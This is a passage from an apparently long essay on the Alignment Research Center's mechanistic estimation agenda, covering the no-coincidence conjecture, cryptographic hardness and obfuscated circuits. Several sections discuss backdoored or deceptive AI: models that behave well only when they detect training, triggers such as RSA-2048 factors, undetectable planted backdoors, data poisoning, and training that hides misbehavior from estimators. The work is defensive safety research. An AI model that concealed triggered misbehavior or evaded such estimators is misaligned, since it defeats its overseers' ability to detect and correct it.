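So even for random networks, the principle has support only in some regimes. Wu and colleagues list very deep networks, and narrow networks at high accuracy, as open problems.

### From random to trained weights

None of these successes tests the idea that every coincidence has a short explanation. In each case θ is empty and π is unnecessary because, according to ARC, a randomly initialized network has no structure that needs pointing out. A test would require a network on which the standard calculation gives the wrong answer and short advice corrects it. The random results do provide a good estimate of what a network would do if its weights had no special structure. Without that baseline, it would be hard to say which behaviors need explaining.

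Training can make cumulant propagation inaccurate, because gradient descent may make particular high-order cumulants large while the algorithm tracks only low-order ones. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using gradient descent on a calculated error instead of a sampled one. This method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random networks. Hilton suspects that advice could identify the cumulants that matter, and that each training step could update the advice.

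ARC's first attempt at trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer stay random and serve as c. The weights out of it serve as θ and can be anything, including the result of gradient descent. The network's single output has its own activation function.

If the output were just a weighted sum, its average would be easy to calculate, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output of trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. But the mean and variance don't determine how often the output is extreme. The probability of landing at least ten standard deviations above the mean is 8 × 10⁻²⁴ for a Gaussian, and it can be as high as 1/101 for another distribution with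 the same mean and variance.

Because of the final activation function, ARC's problem depends on the whole distribution of the weighted sum, so Neyman and colleagues write that sum as a polynomial in the inputs and let π list the coefficients. If the hidden layer is wide enough compared with 1/ε², all the coefficients that G needs fit within the length limit. Every cumulant of the weighted sum is then an infinite series of products of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, G can add up enough of the series by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, Neyman and colleagues were still looking for a faster way in 2025. A complete solution would be the first case in which advice substantially helps G, but it would cover only one trained layer. ARC said in mid-2026 that good estimation methods for fully trained networks are hard to design, even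 for tiny ones.

### Inputs fixed in advance

All of these results also assume an input distribution, such as uniform bits or Gaussian numbers, chosen before the estimator runs. ARC acknowledged when it first posed the estimation problem that even a perfect estimate would miss a trigger that the chosen distribution leaves out.

Neyman and colleagues partly answer this by noting that M can include a generative model that turns uniform random bits into a structured distribution of realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals. The estimate is then only as good as the generator. More broadly, they plan to search for a distribution that makes catastrophes as likely as possible while training the network to avoid them. They note that the search would have to cover inputs that nobody can construct, such as the factors of a 2,048-bit number used in cryptography. The matching sampling principle doesn't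 include this search, and none of the solved cases tests it.

The Alignment Research Center has more recently proposed learning the input distribution from real data and applying mechanistic reasoning only to the network. It argues that training may have optimized a network's weights to look safe, whereas nothing has optimized the world's data to deceive anyone.

For example, suppose an input is a single Gaussian number with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and the bad event is an input above 5. Ten thousand observations would almost certainly include no bad event, but they determine the mean to within about 0.01, which is enough to calculate the event's probability, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, to within about 5%. However, the calculation assumes the distribution is Gaussian even in its far tail, where there are no data to check this. ARC says it has spent very little time on this part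 of the problem.

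## Networks with hidden structure: explanations that exist but cannot be found

A network that computes a cryptographic function has structure, unlike a network with random weights. That structure sometimes makes the network's output probability easy to estimate. In other cases, a short explanation exists but no efficient algorithm can find it.

### Estimating a hash without inverting it

SHA-256 processes each block of its input in 64 rounds of simple operations on 32-bit words. Checking that an input has a given 256-bit hash takes one evaluation, but finding such an input is infeasible. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) uses this difference to build test questions for AI search systems. With N candidate answers, a system has to check on the order of N of them, because the hash doesn't help narrow the search.

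Wu and Hilton's estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for any one output treats the output bits as fair coins. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano and colleagues derive this assumption by treating the inputs to each operation in the circuit as independent. For example, one operation takes the majority of three bits. If those bits are fair and independent, their majority is 1 in four of the eight cases, so it is also fair. Under this approximation, essentially every intermediate value is uniformly random. The inputs aren't actually independent, because SHA-256 uses each word several times, but nobody has found that this noticeably favors any output.

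The accuracy of the estimate depends on the length of the inputs. About 2²⁵⁶ of the 512-bit inputs should have any given hash, and the actual number would typically differ from this by only about one part in 2¹²⁸. With 256-bit inputs, the expected number is one. If the hashes behave like independent random draws, there is a 37% (1/e) chance that no input has the given hash, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is exactly right on average over all outputs, because their probabilities add up to 1, but the true probability would then be zero for more than a third of them.

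Sometimes we can know p exactly but cannot find a single input that triggers the output. RSA-2048 is a published 2,048-bit number, the product of two 1,024-bit primes that nobody is known to have found. Suppose a network takes two 1,024-bit numbers as input and outputs 1 if their product is RSA-2048. Exactly two inputs trigger this output, one for each order of the factors, so p = 2/2²⁰⁴⁸, or about 10⁻⁶¹⁶.

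### A secret seed

Estimation becomes much harder when the inputs are shorter than the outputs. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits. No efficient program can tell its outputs from truly random strings noticeably better than chance. Fix a 256-bit string y, and let a network output 1 on a 128-bit input x exactly when G(x) = y. Anyone can read y in the network's last layer.

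If y is random, p is almost certainly zero. G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so y is one of them with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. But if y = G(s) for a random seed s, the network outputs 1 on s, so p is at least 2⁻¹²⁸. An estimate within any fixed factor of p is zero in the first case and positive in the second. An efficient estimator that was usually right about both kinds of network would therefore distinguish G's outputs from random strings, which contradicts the definition of G.

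This shows that multiplicative estimation is hard on average, not only in the worst case. Anyone can generate hard networks by tossing coins, and even an estimator that was correct on 51% of each kind would break G. But the result depends on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist exactly when one-way functions do, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. The satisfiability algorithms of October 2026 don't contradict this assumption, because they take far longer than polynomial time.

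The argument works only for extremely small probabilities. With 30-bit seeds, p would be about 10⁻⁹, and trying every seed would take only about a billion runs.

The 128-bit seed s is a short explanation of why p is positive, and running the network once on s confirms it. Without s, treating G's outputs as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for both kinds of network. This is again exactly right on average over all y, but too low by a factor of at least 2¹²⁸ when y = G(s). Given s, the estimate rises to about 2⁻¹²⁸.

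When y is random, p = 0 needs no such explanation. There are 2¹²⁸ inputs, and each produces y with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so we expect 2⁻¹²⁸ hits, and finding none is no coincidence. By contrast, a reversible circuit with the property P has no hits where we would expect 2ⁿ. There may also be no short proof that p = 0. If Rudich's conjecture is true, then for some generators, most random strings have no short proof that they lie outside the range.

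Even a hit would not be an outrageous coincidence by Hilton's standard, under which an event needs a reason if its probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ after n bits of selection. Choosing y allows 256 bits of selection, and the probability of a hit is about 2⁻¹²⁸, far above 2⁻²⁵⁶. A hit would also have a short explanation, because naming an input is always enough to prove that p is positive. The example is also consistent with the matching sampling principle, which allows additive errors much larger than 2⁻¹²⁸ for any feasible amount of computation.

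### Obfuscated circuits

In the generator example, a reader of the network can at least see that it computes G and compares the result with y. Obfuscation can hide even the method of computation. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomized program that rewrites a circuit without changing the function it computes. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function, no efficient program can tell which one a rewritten circuit came from. Boaz Barak and colleagues began the study of such obfuscators in 2001, and Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one in 2021 that is secure under well-studied assumptions.

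The Alignment Research Center (ARC) slightly overstates indistinguishability obfuscation when it describes it as hiding everything about an algorithm except its input-output behavior. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do that for every program. Canetti and colleagues (2025) point out that the weaker guarantee indistinguishability obfuscation does provide doesn't imply any computational hardness by itself, since it could be met even if P = NP. In that case, a fast algorithm could replace each circuit with the first equivalent one in a standard list, erasing every difference between equivalent circuits. Combined with P ≠ NP, however, the guarantee implies public-key encryption.

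Obfuscated circuits might seem to be counterexamples to the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose a reversible circuit has P for an obvious reason, such as a NOT gate on every wire. Obfuscating the circuit can hide that reason while preserving P.

But the advice can contain the original circuit, a proof that this circuit has P, and the random bits that the obfuscator used. The verifier V checks the proof, runs the obfuscator again with the same random bits, and accepts if the result matches the given circuit gate for gate. V runs in polynomial time because the obfuscator does. It never accepts a circuit that lacks P, because the original and obfuscated circuits compute the same function. The Alignment Research Center's conjecture requires only that such advice exist, even if nobody could recover it from the finished circuit.

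This argument covers only circuits made by obfuscation, but many long circuits that compute the same function as a NOT gate on every wire were not made that way. Jordan showed that deciding whether two reversible circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete, so these circuits can't all have short proofs that they compute this function unless NP = coNP. V would have to accept all of them on the basis of something weaker than a proof.

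### Detecting a trigger when it appears

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to plant backdoors in some kinds of neural network that no efficient inspection of the finished network can detect. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore study an easier task for the defender, which is to recognize the trigger when it arrives as an input. They define it as a game:

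1. An attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f with yes/no outputs from some class.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that differs from f on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

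The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that outputs 1 only on the trigger, then alter it to output 1 only on another random input. The defender could not distinguish the original function from the altered one.

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends mainly on the class's VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The best defender's error probability is roughly proportional to dε, so defense works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

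The defender relearns the function. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses only those labels to predict the output on the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it usually misses every input on which f and f* differ, so the defender is effectively predicting f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the actual output. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁹, each sample contains 200 million inputs, and the error probability is at most about 1.5 in 100,000.

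The general prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time defense exists for every class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no polynomial-time defense works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This holds even if f and f* differ on only one input. An efficient defender can then do at most negligibly better than a coin flip.

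Decision trees have a defense that doesn't relearn the function. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 with probability 2⁻³⁰, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million ends at depth 30 or more. The defender can therefore flag every input that reaches such a leaf and rarely raise a false alarm.

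If ε is small enough, the attacker can't avoid these deep leaves. Suppose f and f* both reach leaves at depth 29 or less on the trigger. Together the two paths fix at most 58 input bits, and the functions differ on every input that shares those bits, which is at least 2⁻⁵⁸ of all inputs. This is impossible if ε is less than 2⁻⁵⁸, so at least one of the two leaves must be deeper than 29. The attacker chose f before the random trigger was drawn, so the trigger rarely reaches a deep leaf in f, and the deep leaf is almost always in f*.

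Christiano and colleagues call this defense mechanistic because it runs the tree only on the suspicious input and examines how the tree reached its output. Extending it to logical formulas is difficult. Flagging an input when some gate receives a pattern of bits that is rare for random inputs can fail. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input even though every gate receives every pattern at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula makes the exceptional case visible, but no one knows whether an efficient defense exists for all polynomial-size formulas.

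The game is an analogy for an AI system that behaves well only when it sees signs that it is in training. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because such a system need not use a random trigger. They also find learning-based defenses unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process would have produced the bad behavior. But AI developers, unlike the defender in the game, can observe the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

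### Building the explanation during training

ARC accepts that if weights could be adversarially obfuscated, analyzing only the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, which is why it plans to build the explanation during training. Neyman and colleagues call the formal version "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a string of random choices r, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, into finished weights θ = T(r). The claim is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same random choices into advice π = E(r), with

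Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

A mechanistic estimator given θ and π must then do at least as well as sampling, on average over r and contexts. If E takes as long as T, the compute needed for training doubles, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small increase for avoiding catastrophe. The bound also allows larger constant factors.

Both cryptographic examples are easy in this setting. If T draws the seed s and stores y = G(s) in the weights, E can copy s into the advice π. If T obfuscates the network as its last step, E can keep the unobfuscated version. ARC hopes that something similar will work for ordinary training. Whenever the network learns a fact, E would add that fact to π. The estimate of catastrophic risk would then account for any plan that depends on the fact, even if nobody could extract the fact from the finished weights.

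But under the formal statement, a suitable E still only has to exist for each T. Suppose a stranger draws s and publishes only y = G(s), and y ends up in the training data. An E with s written into its code would satisfy the statement, but the developers couldn't write it, because they would learn y but not s from watching training. ARC assumes that nobody has optimized the world's data to deceive anyone, but acknowledges data poisoning as a possible exception.

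It is also unclear what form the advice should take. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle completely explain the finished network, but the only obvious way to use this explanation is to repeat the training. ARC suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

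Neyman and colleagues propose a related approach in which π is a shorter program that quickly reconstructs θ. An estimator designed for networks without special structure could then work on this compressed version. In the generator example, s is a compressed version of y, whereas a random y almost never has such a compression. Neyman says it is unclear whether E would always have enough time to find the compression.

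For the network with one very wide hidden layer and trained output weights, ARC believes that E can learn the coefficients in π in parallel with gradient descent. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks, which ARC offers as challenging tests for attempts to explain networks completely. Networks this small take little compute to retrain, so a missing training record can't be the main obstacle to explaining them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation but could plausibly obfuscate a network in a looser sense.

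### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become skeptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that finding good explanations may be infeasible even with access to training. One problem is how E should use its limited computation. A network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. If E looked for the deepest explanation, it might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach anything related to deception.

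ARC's answer in 2026 is that E should build one explanation of the whole network, with roughly as many parameters as the network itself, so that it no longer has to choose what to explain. The estimator would deal with unstructured details and could handle more of them with more computation. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. ARC concedes that explaining the whole network makes the overall plan look much more ambitious.

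Matolcsi's biggest worry about explanations was that some facts have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its training data, and an explanation of the network has to take this as given. But if the explanation is also allowed to take as given that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, it could miss deception entirely.

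ARC now says that E may assume only facts about the data, and that it should prefer simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so E should derive it from the network's computations. This seems reasonable for these two examples, but ARC has not tested it on a realistic network.

A correct explanation of the network might still give a poor estimate of p. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt has three rare properties at once, each appearing in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, they coincide with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. ARC usually responded that the estimate only has to reflect what the model "knows" about such correlations. Matolcsi writes that after a year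 at ARC, he still couldn't explain what this means.

Matolcsi also discusses a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Those factors have an astronomically low probability under any distribution that testers can construct. Even a perfect estimate of p would be so small that training against it would probably not change the behavior. The search that Neyman and colleagues plan would therefore have to include distributions from which nobody can efficiently sample, such as "the two prime factors of RSA-2048, in random order", on which this model misbehaves with probability 1. A mechanistic estimator might be able to use this definition without knowing the factors, but an automated search would first have to find it among countless others. He knew of no proposed solution.

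Monitoring training also poses a practical problem. A company may want to keep adapting a base model that it trained years earlier without running E. In that case, Matolcsi thinks ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

Matolcsi gives the ambitious version of ARC's plan roughly a 0% chance of success and recalls that his former colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. ARC judges this part of its work by whether it can find good toy examples of structure and advice in simple models of computation, and says that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

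## What a false conjecture would mean for worst-case safety estimates

ARC doesn't yet know how to find explanations for trained networks, but better methods could change that. If the no-coincidence conjecture is false, some of those explanations may not exist.

The conjecture is that some fast verifier accepts every circuit with the property P, given suitable advice, and accepts at most 1% of random circuits, whatever the advice. If the conjecture is false, every fast verifier either rejects some circuit with P whatever the advice, or accepts more than 1% of random circuits when given suitable advice.

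A meaningful refutation of the conjecture would show that each verifier fails at infinitely many circuit sizes, possibly on different circuits for different verifiers. No single circuit can make every verifier fail, because we can write any one circuit with P into V's code and have V accept it. Failures at a few small sizes wouldn't matter much, since V could try every input at those sizes. A refutation could never show that a particular trained network has no explanation.

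### Three ways the conjecture could fail

The conjecture could be false merely because of a defect in its statement, which is the least interesting possibility. If the 99% condition has to hold at every size, the conjecture is false at n = 1. Under the distribution that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests, a random circuit of that size is a single random gate on three bits. It has P if it maps all four inputs ending in 0 to outputs ending in 1, which is true of 4! × 4! = 576 of the 40,320 gates, or one in 70. V must accept all of these, which is more than the 1% of circuits it may accept. Adding "for large enough n" fixes the problem. Dunbar and Aaronson's version for tanh networks has a more serious defect of the same type, because its property isn't rare at any size. Failures like these have no implications for trained networks, and ARC explicitly sets them aside when it discusses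 what a refutation would mean.

The conjecture could also fail because of a few contrived circuits, but these could not come from a fast random process that only produces circuits with P. If we had such a process, we could add a rule to V, as with obfuscated circuits, that accepts a circuit if the advice lists random choices that make the process produce it. The rule would cause no false alarms, because every circuit it accepts has P.

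If the only exceptions to the conjecture were circuits that no fast process reliably produces, the practical consequences would be small. Training is a fast process in this sense, and a verifier could rerun it from a record of the random choices made. The verifier's acceptance would then show where the network came from, but would give little information about how it behaves.

Unexplainable circuits would be worrying if they were common, but that is a much stronger claim than the negation of the conjecture, which requires only one missed circuit at each of infinitely many sizes. Dunbar and Aaronson would still treat a refutation as evidence for the stronger claim. They write that inscrutable circuits could then be common and that we should expect them to exist inside AI models.

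How strong that evidence would be depends on the refutation. A weaker version of the conjecture would require V to accept only 99% of the circuits with P. If that version held, the exceptions would be atypical. If it failed too, a typical circuit with P might have no explanation, and a training process that selects networks by their behavior could easily produce unexplainable ones. The little available evidence suggests that typical circuits with P do have explanations, since ARC found obvious structure in the small circuits it sampled. Training might also favor explainable mechanisms because gradient descent, unlike the random sampling of reversible circuits, has to build them in small steps that each improve performance.

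### From a missing explanation to a wrong estimate

If a circuit has P for no explainable reason, an estimator would overestimate the probability of a hit, because P means there are no hits. With n = 100, an estimator that found no structure would put that probability at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, for inputs ending in 100 zeros, when the true probability is zero. A difference this small seems unlikely to affect a safety decision.

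An estimate is dangerous when it is too low because of an unexplained excess of bad outputs, a case the formal conjecture doesn't cover. In one respect an excess is easier to prove than an absence, because Goldwasser and Sipser's protocol can use the bad inputs themselves as evidence. But a red team that could supply those inputs would have little need for the estimator. ARC needs explanations that reveal an excess before anyone has found a bad input, and it expects them to exist for the same reason that it expects the conjecture to be true. A refutation would therefore do indirect damage, by weakening that reason.

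An example that the Alignment Research Center credits to Thomas Read shows how far off an estimate can be when it misses one explanation. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of its inputs. The first layer of a network passes on x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values agree, so the network always outputs 1. An estimator that models one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how the first value was computed, so it treats the two values as independent coin flips and returns 0.5 instead of 1.

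Suppose the network does this with 40 different functions and produces a bad output if all 40 pairs agree. The estimate falls to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, although every output is bad. A short piece of advice, that both layers compute the same functions, is enough to correct the error. If the agreement had no describable cause, no such advice could be written.

Ordinary testing would catch this network immediately, so the danger lies in failures too rare for testing to find. Suppose the true probability of a bad output is 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is 10⁻²⁰. At a billion requests a day, a developer who trusts the estimate would expect one bad output every 100 billion days but would get about one a day.

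Training against the estimate could make the problem worse. Neyman and colleagues plan to search for dangerous input distributions while training the network against them. If both steps rely on an estimate that misses unexplained behavior, the search has nothing to guide it, and training doesn't reward the network for removing the behavior.

Even simple filtering would select for unexplained failures. Suppose that of 1,000 candidate networks, 900 occasionally misbehave for reasons the estimator can use, 99 never misbehave, and one occasionally misbehaves for no describable reason. Rejecting every network with a high estimate leaves 100, and the share with unexplained misbehavior rises from 0.1% to 1%. Gradient descent could have a stronger effect than filtering, because it can change a network until its misbehavior no longer shows up in the estimate. Nobody knows whether this would happen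 more readily than gradient descent removing the misbehavior. Matolcsi raises the general worry that an estimate must be very reliable before anyone trains against it.

### Which guarantees would survive

A false conjecture would mainly undermine the hope of deducing a useful upper bound on risk for every network from its weights and a short explanation. The Alignment Research Center wants an estimator that is robust even when a network has been optimized to look safe. An estimator based on explanations can't be that robust if some networks misbehave for reasons that no short explanation can express.

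Guarantees that hold on average would be less affected if the conjecture were false. Wu and colleagues' theorem about wide random networks doesn't depend on the conjecture. ARC's "train and explain" proposal, which averages over training runs, is still unproved, but it could be true even if a few runs produced unexplainable networks. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of runs can have a squared error more than 100 times the average. This bound would help a developer who trains many networks, but the developer couldn't tell from it whether the network they release is one of the exceptions.

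Importance sampling doesn't need explanations either. If the altered input distribution gives every input some chance of appearing, the average of many estimates approaches the true probability for every network. But almost every estimate can be zero, with the average coming from rare, enormous values. Estimates are more than ten times too high at most 10% of the time, again by Markov's inequality, but no similar limit applies to underestimates. ARC acknowledged in 2024 that its own methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments, so a refutation would not affect the best available method for small language models.

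Formal proofs about small networks would also remain valid, because they don't depend on the conjecture. For example, a verifier can prove a property of an aircraft controller by checking every case. The same is true of results about networks whose structure is easy to analyze, such as a detector with an explicit list of causes or a decision tree of moderate size.

Special cases of a conjecture can hold even when the general claim is false, as happened with the conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted in December 2026. ARC had hoped for mechanistic estimators with a finite cumulative squared error, which is roughly the total of the squared errors as the computing budget grows. Random sampling has an infinite total because its squared error after t runs is proportional to 1/t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. Hilton and colleagues report that a finite total isn't always possible,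 but they found estimators that achieve it for the fraction of assignments satisfying a random CNF formula, for certain sums over random multidimensional tables, and for the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operators. The result for linear operators holds in the worst case, so it requires no assumption about how the operators were chosen.

It might therefore be possible to design networks for which a worst-case estimate always exists, but the difficulty is making them perform well. For example, a chain of linear operators is equivalent to a single linear operator, which is too limited to power a chatbot. ARC thinks its plan requires training a network whose architecture was chosen for performance, without particular regard for interpretability.

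### The argument from complexity barriers

The Alignment Research Center had already argued in September 2024 that estimates can be good enough for safety even though accurate estimation is NP-hard. The argument, in an appendix called "Complexity Theoretic Barriers to Accurate Estimates", starts with three ways to estimate the probability that a random assignment satisfies a 3-SAT formula.

The simplest method treats the clauses as independent. If each of C clauses has three different variables, the estimate is (7/8)^C. For 100 clauses, this is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

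A better method takes into account how many variables are true. Suppose the formula has 100 variables and none of its literals is negated. An assignment with 60 true variables then satisfies a typical clause with probability 94%, compared with 88% for an assignment with 50. The method estimates the probability separately for each possible number of true variables, then takes a weighted average. This gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 128 times the first estimate. (ARC's worked formula for a single clause contains a slip. It gives the chance that all three literals are true, whereas the clause needs only one.)

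The last method adjusts the estimate for individual variables. If x₁ appears in 20 clauses and is never negated, setting it to true satisfies all 20. Accounting for this raises the independent estimate by a factor of about seven. Combining such corrections for many variables is harder because they interact, so ARC suggests linear regression. This reduces the average squared error over random formulas, but it can return impossible values, such as a negative probability.

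These methods give reasonable guesses without solving 3-SAT, and the guesses improve as the methods account for more of the formula's structure. ARC argues that such guesses may be enough. It imagines an AI system that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular formula F. If someone chose F at random, (7/8)^C is exactly the average chance of catastrophe over all the formulas they could have chosen. It may be impossible to tell whether this particular F has a satisfying assignment, but the estimate is fair given what anyone could know.

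If training selected F because many inputs satisfy it, that estimate would be very inaccurate. But in that case, the training process had information about how F was selected, and it used only a feasible amount of computation. ARC hopes to run a parallel process that starts by treating the network as random and updates the estimate as training changes the network. NP-hardness doesn't rule this out, because the theorem applies to an algorithm given an arbitrary formula with no record of where it came from.

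ARC also argues that the estimates don't need to be precise. In its example, a catastrophe detector fires only if an action is extreme in 20 specific directions at once. If each has probability 1/100 and they are independent, the detector fires with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, so a benign system would almost never trigger it. A deceptive system that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe would trigger it far more often, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. An estimate could be off by a factor of a million in either direction and still distinguish the two systems.

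This is a good reply to the demand for precision, but it assumes that the estimator detects whatever makes the 20 directions move together. If it misses this, it returns 10⁻⁴⁰ for both systems. A critic of the proposal made a similar point about a model that waits for someone to factor RSA-2048 and runs several checks to confirm the factorization. When the factorization is real, all the checks pass together, so an estimator that treats them as independent underestimates the probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of checks.

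ARC's appendices describe another difficulty for any method that models the network's internal activations as a probability distribution. Suppose a function of N possible inputs is equally likely to be zero everywhere or to equal 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can efficiently tell which. The sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N). But if the modeled distribution includes only activations that some real input produces, the method's estimate equals the function's average over some distribution of inputs. That average can be positive only if the function equals 1 on some input, so an estimator that can't distinguish the two cases has to return zero.

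Allowing impossible activations solves that problem, but the resulting estimates could have little to do with what the network does if the network checks its own activations for consistency. Those checks always pass on real inputs, but a model that includes impossible activations would predict that they sometimes fail. ARC's tentative answer is to track only summary quantities, such as averages of products of activations, without requiring that any real distribution have those values. Cumulant propagation, which ARC developed later, works somewhat like this, but so far its guarantees cover only random networks.

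The amount of computation could also be a problem. Even tracking only pairwise interactions between weights in the smallest GPT-2 would involve about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs. ARC researchers hope to track only the correlations that training selected and treat the rest as random. This is reasonable if the unselected correlations don't affect the behavior, which is again an assumption about where surprising behavior comes from.

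In one sense, the appendix's argument would still hold if the conjecture were false, because it relies on the network's training history as well as its final weights, and that history can be recorded. But ARC still has to turn the record into something an estimator can use without repeating the training. ARC has no proof that this is always possible, and there would be less reason to expect it if the conjecture were false.

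### What a true conjecture would leave undone

Dunbar and Aaronson think a true conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. Developing a method for auditing networks would still take much more work.

The conjecture is only about whether advice exists. An older Alignment Research Center post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, divided the organization's plan into formalizing what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviors, and checking whether a particular output happened because of a given explanation. The organization had some intuition for why the formalization and the checking should be possible, but it had no simple story for why finding explanations should be, and called that "a natural candidate for the main technical risk". A proof of the conjecture would leave this risk almost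 unchanged.

Advice could also be too long or too slow to use. The conjecture allows advice of any polynomial length. If its length grew with the square of the number of weights in the network, the smallest GPT-2 would need about 15 quadrillion entries. ARC expects the length to be nearly linear, which is a stronger claim than the conjecture.

The advice might not describe anything an auditor cares about. For example, the compression-based verifier requires a saving of only eight bits out of about 186,000 at n = 20. The conjecture could be true because every circuit with P allows that saving, but that saving would hardly explain why the circuit has no hits. An auditor also needs a probability, but V returns only a verdict.

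Finally, the conjecture is about circuits that receive uniformly random bits. Matolcsi gives an example with inputs that are nearly as simple, in which ChatGPT is prompted with ten words chosen at random from a dictionary. The task is to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible, because a story can reach that ending in so many unlikely ways. If the model can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what is on the internet. The conjecture, if true, might suggest that the model's own contribution has an explanation, but it would provide no information about the web.

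### How much would researchers change their minds?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has said that refuting the conjecture might cause it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change its research direction. This commitment is unusually clear, although the exception for defects in the conjecture's statement leaves room for judgment. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi calls the no-coincidence principle the cornerstone of the agenda. He finds the principle somewhat plausible for mathematics but doubts that anyone can create a formal language for all heuristic arguments.

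Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, used to think ARC had no good reason to combine logic and statistics, since proofs establish what must be true while statistical models describe what is typical. The no-coincidence principle changed his mind after a conversation with Scott Aaronson. A circuit might always output 0 because one part of it searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and finds none, which takes a proof to explain. Another part might behave like a random 100-digit hash that is very unlikely to be all zeros, which takes a statistical argument to explain. Any complete account of why circuits have surprising properties would need both proofs and statistical arguments.

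Vaintrob still expects the most ambitious versions of the principle to fail. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in a given system, and circuits can encode such statements. Cryptography can hide a reason from anyone without the key. He also sketched an argument that adding heuristic arguments to ordinary logic can't really change it, except perhaps by adding axioms.

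A field can make progress when its general problem is hopeless. Number theorists have developed powerful methods for the equations they care about, even though whole-number solutions of polynomial equations can encode any logical statement. Vaintrob therefore suggests that ARC spend less time on universal claims and more on particular systems. This seems right for safety too, because a refutation that relied on Gödel's work or on exotic circuits would be important for mathematics but might have very little bearing on a given chatbot.

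ARC's recent work has moved in this direction, though its aims are still large. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet". Another researcher who had returned to ARC, replying to Matolcsi, proposes a more direct test than the conjecture. When a fully specified computation generates a network's inputs, ARC now expects to explain all of the network's behavior without appealing to unexplained facts about the world.

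The researcher's example is a chess-playing network that faces a fixed opponent. ARC should be able to calculate how much the network's chance of winning falls if it loses its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games. After December's counterexample, "at least as accurately" may be a safer standard. If ARC couldn't meet even that standard for a small trained network, ARC would have a problem whether or not the conjecture was true.
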